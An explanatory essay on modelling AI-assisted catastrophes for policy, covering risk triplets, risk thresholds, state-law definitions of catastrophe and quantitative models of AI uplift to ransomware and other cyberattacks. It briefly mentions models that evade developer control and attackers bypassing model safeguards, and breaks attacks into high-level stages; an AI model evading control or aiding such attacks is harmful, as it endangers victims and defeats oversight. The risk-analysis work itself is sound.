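# Modelling and simulating AI catastrophes to inform policy

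## What it means to model an AI catastrophe

Modelling an AI catastrophe means working out how an AI system could contribute to large-scale harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. A model sets out who or what starts the chain of events, which steps have to follow, how likely they are and how much damage results. Governments and AI companies use such models when deciding which systems can be released to the public, which safeguards must be in place first and what kind of body should oversee the developers.

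Policymakers have to decide how to manage AI risks before the harm has occurred. A road-safety regulator can count last year's crashes and see whether a lower speed limit reduced them, but AI has almost no equivalent record. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that few data link realised harm to the use of AI systems, which makes risk models hard to check against events. Decisions can't wait for better data, however. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a company that releases a system necessarily accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone has written that level down.

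Four tools help with the decision, and they produce different things. A risk model starts from a risk scenario, which is a specified path from an actor or a fault through a series of steps to a defined harm. It attaches numbers to that path to produce an estimate, such as dollars of damage a year. Forecasters supply probabilities, often conditional ones, such as the chance of a major epidemic within a year if AI systems can guide a novice through a given laboratory procedure. Expert elicitation means collecting such judgements from specialists by a fixed procedure, with uncertainty ranges. AI risk models rely heavily on it because statistics can supply few of their inputs.

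In a tabletop exercise, people play ministers, officials or executives responding to a crisis, and the organisers learn where preparation is weak, such as a power that no agency holds or a warning that reaches the wrong people. Because the crisis is scripted, the exercise is not evidence of how likely such a crisis is. In simulations of competition, players or computer programs act as rival developers or states and choose between speed and caution. These simulations show what each side has reason to do, given the pay-offs the designers assumed. Exercises and simulations of competition are more useful for designing an oversight body than for setting a numerical limit, which depends mostly on risk models and forecasts.

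### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Much of the quantitative work rests on a definition from the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers for any one scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), with s for the scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage. The risk is the full list:

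R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

An analyst can build a risk curve by sorting the list of scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The curve shows the chance of suffering at least that much damage for each level of damage.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence", because the product puts a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance on the same footing. Risk analysts still take the point: Paté-Cornell (2025) describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. The product survives because it is convenient. Multiply a probability per year by a loss in money and the result is a sum per year, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, treats as one way among several of summarising the list of triplets. Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation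 SaferAI, use a three-part version of the product for AI:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the measurable result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. They defined the probability scale with a lottery basket of a thousand numbered coupons, where a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this view, probability is needed precisely when data are scarce, and an analyst can state a belief about an unknown frequency, such as 90 per cent confidence that attacks of a given size happen less than once a decade. Nearly all the inputs to AI risk models are statements of this kind. Kaplan and Garrick added that two rational people with identical evidence must assign identical probabilities, but actual experts seldom share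 all their evidence, and they disagree.

They also addressed a complaint that applies strongly to AI, that the danger lies in the scenarios the analyst did not think to list. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability in the same way as the rest, using the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. This is more reassuring when the record is long. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple textbook formula, n years without an event imply a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next year. That chance is about one in a thousand after a thousand uneventful years, but one in five after three. Advanced AI systems have a short record, and each new model partly resets it.

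### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to break into companies' networks and extort money. An attempt succeeds only if the attackers get in, then gain control of important machines, then avoid detection long enough to do damage, and finally force a payment. The probabilities of the four steps are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Each is conditional: 0.4 is the chance of gaining control among attackers who have already got in, who are probably more skilled than those who failed. The chance that an attempt goes all the way is the product,

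0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

With 1,000 attempts a year and a loss of $1 million for each success, expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. This is the baseline, the estimated risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. In this example, an AI system then doubles the chance of the last step, perhaps by writing more convincing demands, and doubles the number of attempts by drawing in new attackers.

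| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 0.02 | $20 million |
| Last step doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.04 | $40 million |
| Last step and attempts both doubled | 2,000 | 0.04 | $80 million |

The difference from the baseline is the uplift, here $20 million and then $60 million a year. Doubling any other factor would have had the same effect on the total, but some factors have more room to grow than others. Help at the hardest step has the greatest potential effect, because raising the last step's probability from 0.2 to 1 would multiply the result by five, while raising the first step's from 0.5 to 1 would only double it. Small gains across several steps can also add up to a large one. If an AI system raises the probability of success at each of the four steps by a fifth, the overall chance of success slightly more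 than doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), although a tester who looked at any one step might see little to worry about.

Errors compound in the same way. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of 1.5, the true baseline is about $101 million a year, and if all four are too high by that factor, it is about $4 million. Modellers therefore give every input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and collects the results into a distribution. Independent errors partly cancel in the simulation, but a bias shared by all the experts does not.

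Attackers often have more than one way to reach a goal. If one route works with probability 0.2 and another with 0.3, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that both fail:

1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44

Adding 0.2 and 0.3 would double-count the cases in which both routes would have worked. Independence is a strong assumption, though. The combined chance is 0.3 if both routes exploit the same weakness, so that the first works only where the second does, and 0.5 if they never work in the same place. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, criticise published estimates of AI risk because they tend to overlook such dependencies. Engineers have standard diagrams for laying them out. A fault tree works backwards from the harm to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an event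 tree works forwards from an initial event through its branches.

The example also shows what Kaplan and Garrick disliked about reducing risk to probability multiplied by harm. A thousand independent extortion attempts a year, each with a 0.02 chance of success, cost between roughly $11 million and $29 million in about 19 years out of 20. A single attack that would cost $2 billion and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in any year has the same expected harm of $20 million a year. An insurer could budget for the extortion, but the single attack would cost nothing in most years and $2 billion in a year when it happened.

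### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

To turn estimates of this kind into rules, someone has to set a threshold. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Such a threshold can be set on any of three quantities.

A compute threshold is set on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can easily measure this quantity and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a safeguard or a review, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the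 likelihood and severity of harm itself. The best-known example comes from aviation. In the United States, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once per billion flight-hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one every 114,155 aircraft-years.

AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and Murray and colleagues made the same criticism of the companies' safety frameworks at the end of 2025. A capability is a source of risk, but the amount of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well their targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores are inputs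 to a risk model and cannot replace its output.

Koessler and colleagues propose keeping capability thresholds as the working trigger and using risk thresholds to set them. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds risk models and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. In the extortion example, suppose a regulator will tolerate an increase of $20 million a year over the baseline. An AI model that raises the probability of success at the last step from 0.2 to 0.4 reaches that limit, so evaluators need a test that detects when a model gives that much help, and the corresponding score becomes the capability threshold. If public release would also double the number of attempts, a model with the same score would cause an increase of $60 million. The regulator might therefore allow a system to be released to a few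 vetted customers but not to the public.

Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a release decision solely on whether the estimated risk is below the limit, mainly because the estimates are too unreliable. Past incidents are few, rare and extreme events are hard to estimate in any field, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold intelligence on hostile groups. A company that knows the limit can also exploit the uncertainty to arrive at a figure just below it. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require several assessors, including outsiders, each of whom judges one step of the path without estimating the total. For now, they think a risk estimate may be one consideration among others in a release decision, or trigger a notice to the board or the regulator.

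If risk estimates are too weak to decide a release, they are also weak grounds for setting the capability threshold that does decide it. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and want expert judgement and principles of safe design to inform the threshold too. Even without a reliable number, the approach has modest benefits. People argue about the acceptable level of harm before a finished product is waiting for approval, and they do so in units that let them compare a cyber risk with a biological one. If companies set thresholds without any risk estimate, they may unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one field than in another.

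Choosing the level of risk to tolerate is harder still. Across industries and countries, the tolerated likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people runs from one in a million a year to one in a hundred billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. The scope of a limit matters too. Regulators of American rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced this with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. For harms that already exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would normally limit the absolute increase, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The increase also depends on the baseline. If each company may include its competitors' models in the baseline, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

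### The measure of catastrophe in California and New York law

Legislators in two American states have set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025). The bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will materially contribute to either the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

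New York's lawmakers adopted nearly identical wording when they amended the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The amended act uses the phrase "more than fifty people" and the same sum, and it does not count loss of share value as property damage. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The casualty threshold is partly a result of negotiation. Before the amendment, New York had set it at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

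Both definitions require more than harm on the scale of the headline figures. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The extortion in the worked example would not qualify, for two reasons. A thousand successful attacks at $1 million each would cost $1 billion in a year, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The criminals would also be directing the attacks themselves, and on the plain wording that human oversight puts the attacks outside the definition. Legislators also excluded risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, which is roughly the legal equivalent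 of subtracting a baseline.

Neither definition contains a probability. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of such an incident is material, and the wording would not resolve the disagreement. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, the legislators set the severity part of a risk threshold but not the likelihood, and they required large developers to define their own capability thresholds.

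## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The fullest public trial of quantitative AI risk modelling so far concerns cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each covering one kind of attacker and one kind of attack, and estimated how annual damage changes as attackers gain access to more capable AI. They published enough of their working for an outsider to retrace one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. In these attacks, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. The method has six steps: choose the scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the baseline, select indicators of AI capability, estimate the uplift and combine the estimates.

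### Scenarios and structure

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of the three yield 560 combinations, according to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues. The team narrowed these to nine with advice from four cybersecurity specialists. They favoured attacks that have been common, dropped implausible pairings such as a hobbyist attacking a power grid, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give more than negligible help. They graded attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs (level 1) to the top units of the most capable states (level 5).

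| Attacker level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller firms and regional banks | Email fraud that diverts invoice payments |
| 2 | Organisations holding sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| 2 | Smaller firms | Theft of login details for sale to other criminals |
| 3 | Banks, retailers and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| 3 | Small businesses | Ransomware |
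| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| 4 | Regional electricity distributor | Sabotage |
| 4 | Large electricity company | Sabotage |
| 5 | Aerospace and weapons contractor | Espionage |

The team left out attacks for which they expected little uplift, so a rise in risk across most of the nine models is weak evidence about how often AI helps cybercriminals in general. They also counted only economic damage, although they note that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people.

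In the small-business model, the attacker is a group of about ten professionals with resources of around $1 million, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. To calculate expected harm, the model splits attempts per year into the number of such groups and the attempts each group makes. AI may bring in new criminals or let existing ones work faster, and this split keeps the two effects separate.

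To estimate the chance of success, the team divided the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad aims. They included a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The ransomware model leaves out three of the 14 aims. One of these is evading defences, which already affects the chance of success at other steps and would have been counted twice. The team also considered mapping one representative network and every path through it, but no single network captures the variety of real ones, data are sparse at that level of detail, and experts would have had to estimate too many values.

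Two of the remaining steps, scouting for victims and preparing tools, have a probability of 100 per cent, because an attack on a company begins only once the group has done both. AI can also improve this preparation, so experts have to remember to count that improvement in the later steps.

### The baseline

The table gives the baseline probabilities for the other steps. The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the team saw a 5% chance of a value below the low figure and a 5% chance of one above the high figure.

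| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running the attackers' own code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding important systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
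| Copying data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Obtaining payment | 15% | 30% | 50% |

As in the extortion example, each figure is conditional on success at the earlier steps, so the chance of completing the attack is the product of all ten. The most likely values give a 6.4 per cent chance of encrypting the files and a 1.9 per cent chance of being paid. These results are only a rough guide, because multiplying most likely values does not generally give the average. The team obtained their averages by simulation.

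Setting a baseline takes a lot of judgement, as with the number of groups. The team assumed that about 700 criminal "affiliates" rent ransomware from its developers, partly by extrapolating from LockBit, which had 193 affiliates in its prime. They took about 200 of the 700 to be groups of roughly ten people, and thought that 40 per cent of these groups pursue companies of the right size. Of those, they kept the 40 per cent that both steal and encrypt data, and then the 29 per cent of the remainder that get in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from one to 40.

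The estimate of attempts per group draws on three calculations. These gave about 150 a year based on the group's working hours, about 350 based on records of successful attacks, and about 400 based on the income needed to keep a group motivated. The final estimate was 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The second and third calculations assume that about 10 per cent of attempts succeed technically, whereas the table implies 6.4 per cent. With that figure, they would give roughly 550 and 630 attempts, both above the range. The mismatch could mean that either the estimated number of attempts or the probabilities of success are too low. Public data can't show which, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often conceal their losses.

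An expert in the relevant field reviewed each baseline. Murray and colleagues report that, to test whether reviewers would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested. The team also acknowledges that a reviewer may be biased towards the numbers he is shown, which could happen even if he catches a planted error.

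### From a benchmark score to a probability

To estimate uplift, the researchers needed a key risk indicator, a measurable property of an AI system that experts could tie their judgements to. They examined two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and chose two. Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Both contained tasks that AI systems could not yet solve, so they could also be used to describe more capable systems.

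The experts judged a hypothetical AI system defined by the hardest task it can solve. Such a system solves that task and everything easier more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at anything harder. The experts estimated the attackers' chance of, for example, gaining administrator rights if they had full access to the system. They did this for five tasks of rising difficulty, which produced a scale that links test performance to probability. An analyst can then place any AI system with a known score on the scale without consulting the experts again.

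Real systems do not fit the scale exactly, because they can fail easy tasks and solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from OpenAI's Codex agent running the o3 model, which solved five of the 47 tasks in the team's difficulty ranking. Those tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, for a total of 113. That total is enough to cover ranks 1 to 14, which add up to 105, but not ranks 1 to 15, which add up to 120. The team therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder tasks.

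The team then matched this level to one of the five BountyBench tasks that the human experts had considered. They chose a task ranked 13th in their worked example but 16th in their list of tasks. If 16th is correct, the task is beyond the level they had assigned to the agent, and the human estimates for current AI are set too high on this benchmark.

### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

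The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part in a modified Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss one another's reasoning, and then estimate again. Forecasters with strong track records led the discussion.

To limit the work, the team did not ask experts about steps with a baseline probability of 85 per cent or more. The ransomware model keeps four such steps at their baseline values. Their combined probability is 0.59, so fixing them could understate the risk by a factor of at most 1.7. The experts estimated the probabilities of the other six steps, the number of groups, the attempts per group, the size of the ransom and the victim's recovery costs. These ten factors, at five levels of AI capability, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and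 the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them.

The experts mainly discussed what limits criminals. Some expected AI to bring in new groups. Others replied that ransomware operators want deposits from their affiliates and that victims pay only gangs with a reputation, and AI provides neither the deposit nor the reputation. Most of the time-consuming work is technical, so AI could speed it up, but a group might not want the attention that extra attacks would bring. Whether AI would get victims to pay more often was among the most disputed points, because skill at hacking puzzles is a poor guide to skill at negotiation.

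Estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. The correlation between how far an expert's estimates were from the group average and how wide their ranges were, which would ideally be high, varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

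The process takes weeks or months, and the team carried it out only for the small-business ransomware model. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced every estimate of uplift, answering in turn as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. In the prompts, the team gave Claude the baseline, asked what skills the benchmark task requires, and took it through possible reasons for over- or underconfidence. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

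Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware model, so the team could compare them. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied: if two are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times as large, an elevenfold difference. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated experts', in places more than ten times as large. They were also heavily skewed, with a mean above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values accounts for much of the average.

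The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence for simulated experts than it seems, because both groups saw the same baseline, and a step that starts at 70 or 80 per cent has little room to rise. The five personas also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps only because one language model produced them all. They sometimes assigned less uplift to a system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. In an earlier comparison that Murray and colleagues describe, the simulated estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. The humans may also be wrong, and no record of AI-assisted attacks is yet good enough to show which estimates are more accurate.

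### Combining the estimates

Before the simulation can use an expert's answer, software has to turn it into a probability distribution. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 60 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence that the truth lies between 40 and 80. The software looks for a curve that peaks at 60 and has about 80 per cent of its area between those bounds. For probabilities the team used beta distributions, a flexible family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1. For quantities they used a relative, the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b and the mean

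(a + 4m + b) / 6

The distributions are linked by a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Here the arrows run from the two benchmark scores to the steps and quantities that each score informs. Once an analyst fixes the scores, a Monte Carlo simulation produces a distribution of annual losses.

Each run takes all its values from a single expert chosen at random, which keeps each expert's estimates together and preserves the extremes. Suppose one expert expects 4,000 attempts a year with a 4 per cent chance of success, which makes 160 successes, and another expects 1,000 attempts with a 1 per cent chance, which makes 10. The average is 85 successes. If the simulation mixed their answers freely, half of its runs would combine one expert's attempts with the other's success rate and produce 40 successes, which neither expert expects. The overall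 average would fall to 62.5.

### Results at two levels of capability

The team compared the baseline with state-of-the-art AI as of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that can reliably solve the tasks in both benchmarks.

At the 2025 level, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in relative terms for email fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts judged that AI could already write personalised messages and research victims. At saturation, the estimates were higher still and, in most scenarios, more uncertain. For sabotage of a large electricity company, the simulated experts thought that 2025 systems could not help with sophisticated exploits but that a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. If they are right, risk in that scenario could stay nearly flat for some time and then rise quickly.

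The team measured each factor's contribution to the rise in harm on a logarithmic scale, where effects that multiply can be added. If AI doubles the number of groups and quadruples the chance of success, harm rises eightfold, with the first factor accounting for one third of the rise and the second for two thirds. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, because the simulated experts thought the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit it. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. The team had also paired small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed signs for electricity companies.

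In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, estimated risk at the 2025 level was below the baseline. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations that work together. First, the simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but such attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them, and the simulated experts themselves said that a top state unit could limit the problem.

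The second explanation is that the decrease is an artefact of the ranges. Some baseline distributions have a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean above the most likely value. For example, an invented baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 49 has a mean of (1 + 40 + 49) / 6 = 15 under the PERT formula. If a simulated expert leaves the most likely value at 10 but gives a narrower, symmetrical range of 5 to 15, the mean falls by a third to 10, although the expert expects AI to change nothing. Even an expert who expects an increase, and gives a most likely value of 12 with a range of 7 to 17, produces a mean of 12, which is below the baseline mean of 15.

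The simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way, and in the espionage model all four main factors fell. The team does not separate the two effects, so it is unknown how much of the falls is due to the artefact. Rerunning both models with distributions of the same shape before and after uplift would help to answer this. Until then, the falls are poor evidence that AI hampers skilled attackers. The same problem lowered individual factors in three of the seven scenarios where total risk rose, so some of the reported increases are probably too small.

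### Where the assumptions are weakest

The models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. If AI made ransomware attacks twice as likely to succeed, more criminals would presumably attempt them, and harm would more than double. Murray and colleagues give a nearly identical example and say they left such links out to keep the computation manageable. Experts may allow for some of the effect when they estimate the number of groups at each level of AI, but the models do not require their answers to be consistent with each other.

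The models also hold defences fixed, which pushes the estimates in the other direction. The team made this choice because it thinks attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is a fair assumption for the first months after a new capability appears, but it is less convincing for the saturated level, since defenders would have had time to find flaws in their own software with similar tools.

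They also assume that attackers can use everything an AI system can do, either by bypassing its safeguards or by modifying a model with downloadable weights. The team defends this assumption by pointing out that people still bypass the safeguards of leading models. But it makes the estimates the same whether a developer releases a model to the public or to a few vetted customers. A regulator comparing release conditions would need an extra factor for the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, which the team suggests adding as safeguards improve.

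Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, yet email fraud relies on it and showed the largest uplift at the 2025 level. That result therefore depends on a language model's estimate of how well a system that solves hacking puzzles would also write deceptive emails.

Benchmark results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench tasks in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best system the team considered, solved 55 per cent of those its developer ran. Public BountyBench results already lagged behind the newest AI systems at the time of the study, and the team warned that they had probably underestimated current uplift. By October 2026, their "state of the art" was a year old. An analyst can place a newer system higher on the scale, but the scale ends at the hardest task the experts considered, and the models give the same estimate for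 every system beyond that point.

For catastrophes, the greatest weakness is that the experts estimated averages. The resulting distribution shows how unsure they are about mean annual harm, but not how much worse than average a bad year or a single attack could be. A regulator could not use it to find the chance of one incident causing more than $1 billion in damage, the property threshold in California's and New York's laws. If a few enormous attacks cause much of the damage, the averages are probably also too low. The team recommends modelling such extreme events separately.

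An alternative would be to show experts a particular AI system and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. They could then account for reactions by criminals, companies and governments that the multiplication leaves out. Murray and colleagues accept that dividing an attack into parts can miss routes that an expert would consider in a broader judgement, and that experts may each picture a different attack when they estimate the parts. They still favour fairly narrow questions because these are easier to answer and show which steps contribute most to the risk. A defender could not tell from a single total which step to block. Asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate would at least show how much the two differ.

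Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, such as setting a threshold. They think the results can support relative judgements, such as which defences to strengthen first. Comparing one scenario at two levels of AI is safer than ranking the nine scenarios. The comparison uses the same simulated experts throughout, so many of their errors should affect both sides. In the ranking, narrow ranges distort the models with the most lopsided baselines, and low estimates of quantities matter more in some scenarios than in others. Human estimates for more scenarios would help most, because in the one model that has both, the choice between human and simulated experts could change the estimated increase in risk by more than a factor of ten.

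## Setting a common cyber threshold from expected harm

Murray and colleagues did not use their cyber estimates to set a limit. Seven months later, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to set one in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted a minimum threshold that applies to every developer and that outsiders can check, with each company free to adopt a stricter one. Without a common minimum, they argue, a company with a weak or vague threshold pressures its competitors to match it. They calculated how much harm a capable AI system would add under different kinds of release and proposed a test result that should trigger extra safeguards, but the trigger is only loosely connected to the calculation.

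### What the companies have promised

The three leading developers describe dangerous cyber capability in different terms. The table paraphrases their wording as of July 2026. A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Company and level | What crosses the threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Capability |
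| OpenAI, Critical | Building zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None |

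An AI system could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if few attackers could get access to it. Anterola and colleagues still think the two thresholds describe roughly the same degree of danger, so a common minimum is feasible at that level. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies.

Cyber thresholds vary just as much across the wider industry. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed companies' frameworks. Amazon's threshold concerns whether a model gives a moderately skilled attacker more help than public tools already offer. Meta starts from harmful outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but set no threshold.

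OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording stayed the same between that survey in January 2026 and the comparison by Anterola and colleagues in July. But Anthropic, whose earlier policy listed sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting an exact threshold, dropped the category in February. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to cross OpenAI's Critical level, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026).

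Two releases in April 2026 show why the differences matter. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on a simulated network attack, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic still promised cyber defenders a head start when it unveiled the model, but an outsider could not have predicted this response from a published rule.

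### Rebuilding the calculation

The calculation starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, published in early 2026, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90 per cent interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). According to Anterola and colleagues, the estimate draws on 27 earlier ones and three additional sources: a survey of British businesses and one of American individuals, each scaled up to the whole world, and global spending on cybersecurity. It includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

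They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing by low-skilled criminals to sabotage by states. For each kind, they estimated the harm that an AI system as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface:

added harm = usual attempts × proportional increase in attempts × chance that an extra attempt succeeds × loss per success

| Kind of attack | Usual attempts a year | Increase | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
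|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 0.12 | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 0.12 | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 0.20 | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 0.30 | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 0.60 | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
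| Data theft from large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 0.60 | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of attack by elite groups and states | 12 to 2,500 | 2–5% | 0.001–0.01 | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

Only two of the main inputs rest directly on outside evidence. They are the $500 billion total and the 0.60 chance of success against large companies, which is the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues chose the rest themselves and say that expert estimates or incident data should replace their figures. They also adjusted the ten baseline amounts until they added up to $500 billion. The four most common kinds of attack therefore account for 73 per cent of the added harm because of the team's own choice of how to divide the total. The $67.9 billion has no uncertainty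 range because the team left Monte Carlo simulation for later work.

The 0.60 is doubtful because the simulated network has no defenders. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied the step probabilities from the ransomware model in the previous section and got 0.084, about a seventh as large. They leave the gap as an open question, but much of it probably arises because the step probabilities are baseline values for attacks on real businesses, while 0.60 describes an AI system in an undefended simulation. With 0.084, the added harm from attacks on large companies would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

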